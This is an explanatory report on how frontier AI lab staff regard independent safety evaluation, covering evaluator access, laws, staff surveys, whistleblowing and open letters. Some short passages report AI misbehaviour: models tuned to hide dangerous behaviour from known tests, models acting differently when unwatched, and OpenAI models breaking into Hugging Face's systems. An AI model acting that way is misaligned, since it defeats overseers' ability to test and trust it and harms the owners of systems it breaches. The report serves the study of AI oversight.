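# How staff at frontier AI labs regard independent safety evaluation, and why support differs between labs

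## What independent evaluation involves and which staff it affects

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, like hacking, and for bad behaviour, like lying. In an independent, or third-party, evaluation, people the lab does not employ test the models or examine the lab's safety practices. An audit is a stricter form of independent evaluation, in which outsiders check whether a lab's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard.

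Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026). The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that has worked with several frontier labs.

Lab staff affect how well an evaluation goes, whatever their executives have agreed to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels evaluators cannot see. There is far less evidence of what staff think about outside evaluators than of what their employers have promised.

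### Levels of access

Most evaluators test a model through a connection provided by the lab (an API), often shortly before release. They send the model questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. Lab staff provide technical support and the model itself, sometimes in a version without the safety training that makes it refuse harmful requests. People disagree about how much support this takes. Anthropic said that its early work with METR needed "significant science and engineering support on our end". AI Lab Watch, a blog about the labs' safety practices, replied in 2024 that it could not see how sharing plain API access would be a hard engineering problem.

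Evaluators get little time to test models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model and narrowed its assessment, but then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the work is so rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

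Evaluators and labs may both publish results, subject to the contract between them. Some evaluators put their full reports on their own websites, while the lab gives its version in the system card, the document it releases with a new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that labs usually grant non-public access under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

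An evaluator can also check a lab's own risk report against non-public evidence. Staff hand over incident logs, records of what AI agents did inside the company, internal policies, and safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough to use). They may also have to answer questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI filled in a detailed questionnaire about model capabilities, internal AI use and monitoring, and their answers gave METR information that was not in any public document.

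Someone first has to check all those documents for personal data and for matters outside the review, and much of that work falls to lawyers. Lawyers also worry that a document may end up in court once an outsider has it. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of Capital One, an American bank, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

A lab can control publication in several ways. It may have a redaction right, which is a contractual power to have specified information removed from the evaluator's public report. A contract may also require an attestation, which means the evaluator can't publish something it learned until the lab formally confirms it. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a lab withdraw before any findings are published. Such a clause would in practice give the lab a veto over publication.

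In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the lab with access to its systems, documents and staff. Ideally they have employee-level access, comparable to that of staff who do similar risk work. The lab vets them, lends them company laptops and may escort them around the building. They try to break the safety systems, sit in on meetings, read internal messaging channels and interview the people who built the safeguards.

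Interviews with staff give evaluators information that nobody wrote down, and let them compare the official account with what the people doing the work have seen. They also make the lab's management nervous, with some reason, because an employee may informally tell an evaluator about a concern that never reached a manager.

Publication can range from complete silence to a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues propose detailed public reports at least every quarter. The lab would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. In a voluntary assessment, a lab can turn down these terms.

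The less outside evaluators have to take on trust, the more they can vouch for. Brundage and colleagues use this to sort audits into four levels. Writing in January 2026, before anyone had embedded an evaluator in a frontier lab, they put the best existing practice at the lowest level. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

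### The people inside the lab

An embedded assessment can require help from engineering, security, legal and management staff for as long as it lasts. Their jobs give them different interests in independent evaluation, but a person's job is a poor predictor of their opinion of it.

Safety staff are employees who work mainly on alignment (getting models to behave as intended), risk assessment, safeguards or safety policy. They probably have the most to gain from independent evaluation, since an outside finding can back up a warning that managers have ignored. A finding can also embarrass them, because safety or security staff usually built the monitoring systems that evaluators break.

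Capability researchers, who make the models stronger, want to protect their training methods and practice environments, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets. A test just before release can also delay their work. A test that runs alongside training need not delay anything, which may be one reason to expect less friction over it.

For security staff, the risk is a leak. A remote evaluator needs login credentials, which someone could steal. A security team might therefore prefer an evaluator who works in a locked room on a company laptop to a remote one with an API key, even though the evaluator in the room sees far more.

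Lawyers negotiate the contract and consider who might later demand the evaluator's notes. Communications staff have to plan for leaks from sharing a model early, which AI Lab Watch said could include release dates, product details and demonstrations of models misbehaving. Executives decide whether an evaluation happens. Volunteering for one may win some public trust, but it also brings legal and reputational risks that competitors avoid by staying out. Even after executives agree, the lawyers and the security team still have to work out what the evaluator will see.

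### From 2023 to the first embedded assessments

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. In February of that year, OpenAI wrote that it was important for efforts like its own to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised to say more later in the year.

Outsiders saw little come of this. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch complained that many people in AI safety believed METR had ongoing early access to the labs' models, when it seemed to have had none since Claude 2. The blog found one recent case of a lab sharing a model with an evaluator before release. Google DeepMind had apparently given the UK government's AI Safety Institute access to Gemini models, but with their safety training in place and no option to retrain them. The blog used public information, so it could have missed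 private arrangements.

AI Lab Watch did not accept that labs could substitute external red-teaming for independent evaluation. In external red-teaming, experts in fields such as biology try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. By AI Lab Watch's rough figures, a red-teamer spends about 10 hours on a model, while an evaluation team uses tests that took about 10,000 hours to develop.

Embedded work began in 2026. METR placed one evaluator at Anthropic for three weeks in March. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. In mid-September, Anthropic announced an embedded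 team from the consulting firm Accenture. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

### What the EU, Illinois and the White House ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest on model testing. The code is voluntary, but companies can meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that those duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

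Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the two exceptions, which apply if the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or if the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators' access can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activations, and the version with the fewest safety measures.

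Illinois made yearly independent audits compulsory when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit as the step that California and New York did not take. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the text that passed the first chamber, applies the audit duty from January 2028 to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

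The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The company hires and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's other ties to Anthropic would count as one. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

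The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, including by publishing a safety framework and following it. The audit duty does not require the company to let an outsider test a model. NPR wrote in September that no law mandated third-party evaluations, which overlooks Illinois's audit requirement but is close to right about model testing.

The act also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state, to federal authorities, or to certain people within the company. Those recipients do not include the auditor, so a safety researcher who tells the auditor what the documents leave out would have to look for protection elsewhere, perhaps in the state's general Whistleblower Act.

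The White House asks for less in a two-page accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it carries no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

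### What counts as a sign of staff support

None of these commitments is good evidence of what staff think. Executives signed the accord, and they had reasons unrelated to staff opinion. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, discussed the accord in the context of the coming November elections and a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails.

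Company policy also changes too often to be a reliable guide to staff opinion. OpenAI endorsed outside audits in early 2023. In 2024, AI Lab Watch could find no outside evaluator testing OpenAI's models before release, and in 2026 the company promised evaluators employee-like access. It is unlikely that its staff changed their minds twice in that time. Written policies are also often too vague to show what staff think. OpenAI's safety framework provides for independent evaluation "when available and feasible", which both supporters and sceptics could accept.

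What individual employees say and do is better evidence. It comes in four kinds, from the cheapest for the employee to the most costly:

- **Stated opinion** is what someone tells a survey, a journalist or the public. It can cost nothing, especially if it is anonymous, and it is easy to misread. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that people are losing the ability to test how models behave when the models think nobody is watching. That is a doubt about the tests, and it leaves open who should run them.
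- **A signature** on a petition or open letter costs more if the employer can see the name. But petitions tend to bundle several demands, and a signer may care mostly about one of the others.
- **Work done for evaluators** includes answering their questions, preparing documents and building the systems that give them access. It is a sign of support only if the employee had some choice. An engineer who does it because a manager assigned it has shown what the manager wants.
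- **Personal cost borne** means losing a job, money or standing for the sake of outside scrutiny. People seldom do this for a cause they don't believe in. Few ever face the choice, though, and those who do are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

The last three are proxy measures, which stand in for an attitude that nobody measured. They are much better at picking up support than resistance, because an employee who wants to keep evaluators out can use a slow reply or a narrow contract and doesn't need a petition. There may also be a chilling effect, in which people keep quiet or avoid contact with evaluators because they fear punishment, whether or not anyone has forbidden it. If few people at a lab sign something, they may therefore disagree with it, or they may agree and be afraid to say so.

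## What surveys have asked lab staff

Only one published survey seems to have asked lab staff what they think of outside auditors. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues ran it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, in spring 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, and reported the results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Later surveys and interviews have mostly asked insiders about whistleblowing or about how dangerous AI is. Those topics are related to outside auditing, but someone can be very worried about AI without having an opinion on who should test it.

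### The GovAI survey

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people they considered leading experts, from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated statements about what "AGI labs" should do, of which 30 were compulsory and 20 optional. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, and "AGI labs" covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and respondents could also answer "I don't know". Answers were anonymous, and the median respondent took 11 minutes.

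The statement on audits was "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." All 51 respondents were required to answer, and 98% agreed: 43 strongly and seven somewhat. The remaining respondent somewhat disagreed.

However, all 50 statements got a positive average score, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement, so a statement's rank is more informative than the percentage who agreed with it. Model audits came joint third, behind risk assessments before release and tests for dangerous capabilities. Agreeing was also easy for lab staff, because OpenAI had already announced plans for such audits.

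Twenty-five respondents worked at a lab. The table compares their average scores on outside scrutiny with those of two other groups, academics and people from think tanks and nonprofits. Each of those groups had at most 11 people. The second column counts "I don't know" as an answer, but the averages exclude it.

| What labs should do | Agreed, out of those who answered | Lab staff (number) | Academics | Civil society |
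|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits | 50 of 51 | 1.80 (25) | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Commission external red teams | 50 of 51 | 1.76 (25) | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| Increase outside scrutiny as models get stronger | 48 of 51 | 1.62 (24) | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| Pay people who report flaws (bug bounties) | 48 of 51 | 1.62 (24) | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Publish the results of outside scrutiny | 34 of 38 | 1.59 (22) | 1.50 | 1.40 |
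| Commission third-party audits of their governance | 32 of 37 | 1.30 (20) | 1.57 | 1.20 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 43 of 51 | 1.38 (24) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine models before release | 23 of 39 | 1.22 (18) | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Lab staff, academics and civil society had practically identical views on model audits. They differed most on letting researchers from rival labs examine a model, which lab staff liked much more than the other two groups did. Lab staff were less keen than academics on involving governments. Notifying a state body before release scored 0.55 with lab staff, 1.45 with academics and 1.00 with civil society. An internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board scored 1.12 with lab staff, 1.73 with academics and 1.36 with civil society.

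Lab staff may have preferred scrutiny by fellow researchers to scrutiny by officials or auditors. But the groups were small, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the survey had no question about people's reasons.

Schuett and colleagues found a significant difference in overall enthusiasm, with average scores of 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. But their item-by-item figures don't support this, averaging 1.42 for lab staff, 1.34 for civil society and 1.45 for academics over the 50 statements. So the survey is a poor basis for claiming that lab staff want oversight more than outsiders do.

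### How much weight 50 out of 51 can bear

Forty-one of the 92 invitees did not reply. If all of them disagreed with model audits, support among invitees would be 50 out of 92, or 54%. If half of them agreed, it would be 77%. The worst case is far-fetched, since people usually ignore surveys because they are busy, but nothing in the survey rules it out.

The figure for lab staff alone is less certain because the paper doesn't give the sector of the one person who opposed model audits. That person's sector can be inferred from the lab staff's average score of 1.80 and standard error (how much the average would vary from sample to sample) of 0.13. With 25 people, those figures fit 22 who strongly agreed, two who somewhat agreed and one who somewhat disagreed. If all 25 had agreed, with the same average, the standard error would have been 0.08. So the person who opposed audits worked at a lab,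 and 24 of the 25 lab staff (96%) were in favour.

The same arithmetic shows that the only opponents of red teams, bug bounties and governance audits were also lab staff, and may all have been the same person.

With only 25 people, chance could make a large difference. If they had been a random sample of all lab staff, the 95% confidence interval for support for audits would run from about 80% to almost 100%. Missing replies add to the uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues don't report how many lab staff they invited, but if lab staff replied at the same rate as everyone else, they invited about 45. If none of those who didn't reply favoured audits, support would be 24 out of 45, or 53%.

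The bigger problem is that the 25 were far from a random sample. Schuett and colleagues picked organisations first, then people within them, based on their publications, role and likelihood of taking part. They strongly favoured people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They acknowledge that they probably also favoured people they knew, and that those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. They suggest that later surveys include junior and less well-known people.

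A survey designed this way probably reached few capability researchers, security staff or lawyers, who might answer differently from safety specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. If the same is true inside labs, safety specialists' answers are a poor guide to what their colleagues think.

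The survey by Schuett and colleagues also can't show how labs differ, because at least 11 of its 25 lab respondents worked at Google DeepMind. Twelve of the 25 agreed to have their names and employers published, and the twelfth worked at Anthropic. None of the 12 worked at OpenAI, though some of the unnamed respondents may have.

### Agreement in principle and agreement to access

The audit statement leaves out most of what labs and evaluators argue about, including who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, how long the work lasts and who controls the report. It also gives no date, and Schuett and colleagues point out that some people may have taken it to mean now and others in three to five years. They suspect that the abstract wording of their statements raised agreement.

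Respondents also supported restrictions on powerful models more strongly in general than in specific forms. Forty-two of 51 strongly agreed that labs should put appropriate safety restrictions on such models. Only 25 strongly agreed that labs should release them in stages, and 23 that labs should strongly consider offering them solely through an API. Among lab staff, the average score was 1.92 for restrictions in general, 1.32 for staged release and 1.08 for API-only release.

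In 2023, "audit" could mean many things, and a survey respondent might have pictured a few weeks of testing through an API. Even in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist, and that outside assessments paid comparatively little attention to how a company manages risk or to its safety culture. The survey had no statement about anything similar to the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe. The closest statement was about governance audits, and only 20 lab staff responded to it.

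The statement on publishing results has a different weakness. It exempts anything that would "unduly reveal proprietary information" or create significant risk. A lawyer who wants to redact half of an evaluator's report and an evaluator who wants to publish all of it could both agree with that, but they would disagree over who decides what "unduly" means.

Twenty-one of the survey invitees attended a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held on 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open. Participants named several obstacles to good practice, including the fear that information about known risks could be used as evidence in lawsuits against the labs. They also asked how outsiders could examine models without exposing sensitive information. Their remarks were not for attribution, so it is unclear which of these points came from lab staff.

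A more useful survey would ask employees about specific terms, such as whether they would let an evaluator read their team's internal messages or interview them without a manager in the room, and whether the evaluator should be able to publish a finding that the company disputes. Someone who favours audits in principle could easily answer no to all three.

### The AIWI surveys

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, supports AI company employees who want to raise concerns. It has developed a survey with Coventry University that is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core part takes five minutes and an extended part takes ten. Employees can also book an interview.

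The questions cover the concerns staff are aware of, what stops staff from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and the channels for disclosing them. They do not cover outside evaluators, though the answers could help explain why someone might keep quiet with one.

It is difficult to verify that anonymous respondents work at a lab. AIWI relies partly on recruiting through known contacts, which gives some evidence of who opened the survey link. It also asks trivial questions that only lab staff should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and removes contradictory responses. These checks would probably stop a casual impostor, but a former employee could get past most of them.

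AIWI tells participants that it collects no metadata, but also that it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey. Employees who are worried about their privacy may well notice that these statements are hard to reconcile.

AIWI has decided not to compare or rank companies, and respondents don't have to name their employer. It tells them that making their employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt the company. That removes a motive to flatter or punish an employer and probably makes the answers more honest. But without comparisons between companies, the survey won't explain why support for outside evaluation differs between labs. AIWI has promised a report, but it appears not to have published any results by early December 2026.

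Comparing labs would take far more respondents than any survey of lab staff has had. To reliably tell 90% support at one lab from 80% at another, a survey would need about 200 people from each, or 1,200 across the six labs. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, thinks only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 lab employees signed a public letter in July on slowing automated AI development, but the signatories are not a representative sample of the workforce.

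Koch gave interim results from an earlier AIWI survey in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Fifty-five percent of respondents did not know about the internal whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have. About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks. Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and no respondent was confident that the government would understand or act on a concern.

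AIWI distributed that survey partly through its own network, with a separate link for each company, and partly through a public call. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, and a unanimous result often indicates a small or like-minded sample. The finding about policies is harder to dismiss, because people interested in whistleblowing should know more about the rules than most. Koch added that staff at one company seemed confused about whether they could take a concern to the board. Those staff are unlikely to be clearer about what they may tell an outside evaluator.

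Fear can distort survey answers just as it distorts an evaluator's interviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that employees might censor themselves with outside reviewers because they worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or because they stand to gain when the company releases a model or its value rises. The paper recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews, provided that staff believe the anonymity is real.

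Companies can also discourage outsiders who take an interest in their staff. The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) questions the companies themselves, which is easier, but their answers describe company policy rather than staff opinion.

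### Surveys of wider groups

Larger surveys cover broader populations. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, 1,489 people replied. Their median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 10%. About a tenth of the people contacted replied, so missing answers are a much bigger problem than in the GovAI survey. If 98% of respondents in such a survey agreed with something, support among everyone contacted could still be as low as about 10%.

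Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of "AI workers" had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The concern could be about safety, capability or accuracy, so the figure would include an engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim. Asked why they had stayed silent, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. Both fears are plausible at a frontier lab, where equity can be worth a great deal. But "AI workers" is a far wider category than frontier lab staff, so the 82% shouldn't be used as an estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic.

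### Interviews with insiders

Interviews can reveal reasons that a five-point scale misses, but they can't show how common a view is. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, September 2026), published after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic over the dangers of AI, drew on interviews with a dozen employees across the large labs. Six of them described colleagues urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

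Reporters look for people with something to tell, and these employees had strong fears and mainly wanted a slower pace. An employee who wants a pause may welcome outside evaluators as a way to get one, or may see them as a distraction.

The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2026, and had published 12 of the interviews when Smartmania wrote about them. Only one of those 12 interviewees had worked at Anthropic. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that the sample is not representative and has too many people from safety teams. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who also took part in the 2023 GovAI survey, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

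An older set of interviews is more relevant to evaluation. For a report commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), published in TIME that March, described the results. Gladstone quoted lab employees without naming them or their companies. One thought their lab had a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared their lab could not contain an AGI, even though the lab expected to build one soon.

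Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo that many of these people had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they did. Unlike fear of dismissal, this motive for silence would apply even at a lab that never punished anyone. An employee who hopes to persuade managers from the inside might avoid confiding in an outside evaluator for the same reason.

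Gladstone also warned regulators not to rely heavily on evaluations, because a lab that knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, and teaching the model to hide dangerous behaviour is easier than removing it. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices judged that the lab was already doing this. Someone with that opinion might well give third-party testing a low score on a survey, although the objection is to tests that a lab can prepare for. An evaluator with unannounced questions and access to the lab's internal records would be harder to fool.

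## Exit agreements and open letters at OpenAI and other labs in 2024

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing a large part of their pay if they criticised it in public. Their silence before then is therefore poor evidence that they were content. Over the next four months, current and former staff of several labs signed two open letters asking for more outside oversight.

### The exit agreements

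OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, after a set time. OpenAI gave departing staff a release to sign that included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who had seen the agreement, reported that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

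Companies often buy this kind of promise with severance pay. OpenAI instead threatened to take back something people had already earned, and some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8*, he recalled learning that he would lose his equity within 60 days if he refused to sign the exit agreement. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more, and he refused.

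Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that, after Vox published its report on 17 May, Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had been unaware of it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology, in which he wrote "this is on me". However, Gizmodo reported that Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and a former head of personnel had signed some of the documents containing the equity provisions. Altman may have signed without reading closely. Even if OpenAI never enforced the provision, the threat could still keep people quiet.

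OpenAI backed down on 23 May in a memo to former employees, which CNBC saw and described in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The company promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. A spokesperson said OpenAI would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing "a majority" of past employees.

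These concessions let former employees criticize OpenAI, but did not free them to reveal confidential information, such as unpublished test results or how a safety decision was made. A former employee could now tell a newspaper that OpenAI was careless, but might still break a contract by showing an evaluator confidential evidence for that claim.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 12 days after the memo, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signed as current or former OpenAI staff and two as current or former Google DeepMind staff.

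| Employer | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 13 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign the letter by name. Nobody from Meta or xAI signed. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

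The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and the weaknesses of their safeguards that outsiders don't. They said the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. The companies also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signers did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change that. The letter doesn't name OpenAI, but it was the obvious example. Its nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive and did so in November 2023, but he was reinstated within a week.

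Until governments provided effective oversight, the letter continued, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

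1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff take concerns to those bodies or to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
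4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. The second and third are the most relevant to independent evaluation, since a nonprofit like METR could presumably serve as the independent organisation. The letter's signers wanted permission to talk to outsiders. They didn't ask labs to let anyone test a model or inspect a safety practice, though they may or may not have wanted that too.

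OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held told the New York Times, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. She took no position in the statement on any of the four principles. OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, but both were internal, and the signers were asking for external channels. Google declined to comment.

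Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who shared the signers' concern about AGI, gave a more substantial reply. He thought the spirit of the letter was sensible, but that leaks of confidential information from a frontier lab could be dangerous. In his view, the fourth principle would let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit, and a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough. He also worried that lab leaders might stop letting staff warn about AI in public, which they had informally allowed as long as staff kept the company's secrets.

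Achiam overstated how much the letter asked for. The signers accepted that staff should first use a proper anonymous process, once one existed, and should not reveal more than necessary. But the letter seems to let the employee decide whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. Mowshowitz, who was sympathetic to the signers, also thought the fourth principle asked a lot. Staff can show sensitive evidence to an evaluator under a confidentiality contract without publishing it, which avoids much of this problem. Achiam's objection is therefore weaker against embedded assessment than against whistleblowing.

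Nanda's reasons for signing show that a signature was not necessarily a complaint about the signer's own employer. He wrote that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employer. He signed because he thought any lab trying to build AGI must earn public trust, and because he wanted to make clear that the letter was not just about OpenAI.

### The letter on SB 1047

A California State Assembly committee soon opened an analysis with a quotation from the letter and presented SB 1047, a state bill, as a way to strengthen the labs' weak duties to share what they know. California's Silenced No More Act already let workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement (The Markup, 2024).

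The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them. From January 2026, developers of these models would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether they complied with the bill's safety requirements. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material as necessary and also assessed the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff had the power to enforce the rules.

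The company would then have published the audit report. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the state's attorney general could ask for the full version.

Like the Illinois law of 2026, SB 1047 required an audit of compliance but did not require outsiders to test the model. Companies also had to record their own tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them.

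The bill would also have protected employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not extend this protection to employees who told the auditor, the same gap as in Illinois. But it defined "employee" to include contractors who assess such risks, so it might have protected a hired evaluator who reported to the state.

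On 9 September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, current and former lab employees wrote to support it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put their number at around 120, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put it at 113. Tech.co also cited a San Francisco Standard count, which found that 37 of the 113 were current employees of companies that opposed the bill. The count did not break down the other 76, who included former employees and people from Anthropic and xAI.

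The table adds each company's position, as the blog Astral Codex Ten summarised it, and compares the number of signers with rough headcount estimates from 2024. The estimate for Meta covers only its AI research division.

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Current staff who signed | Rough headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | 15 | 1,700 | 0.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed (Google) | 19 | 2,600 | 0.7% |
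| Meta | Opposed | 3 | 1,200 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Qualified support | No count | 500 | – |
| xAI | Supported | No count | – | – |

Too few people signed for the difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind to be meaningful. Meta had three signers, which could reflect less support there or whom the organisers happened to know.

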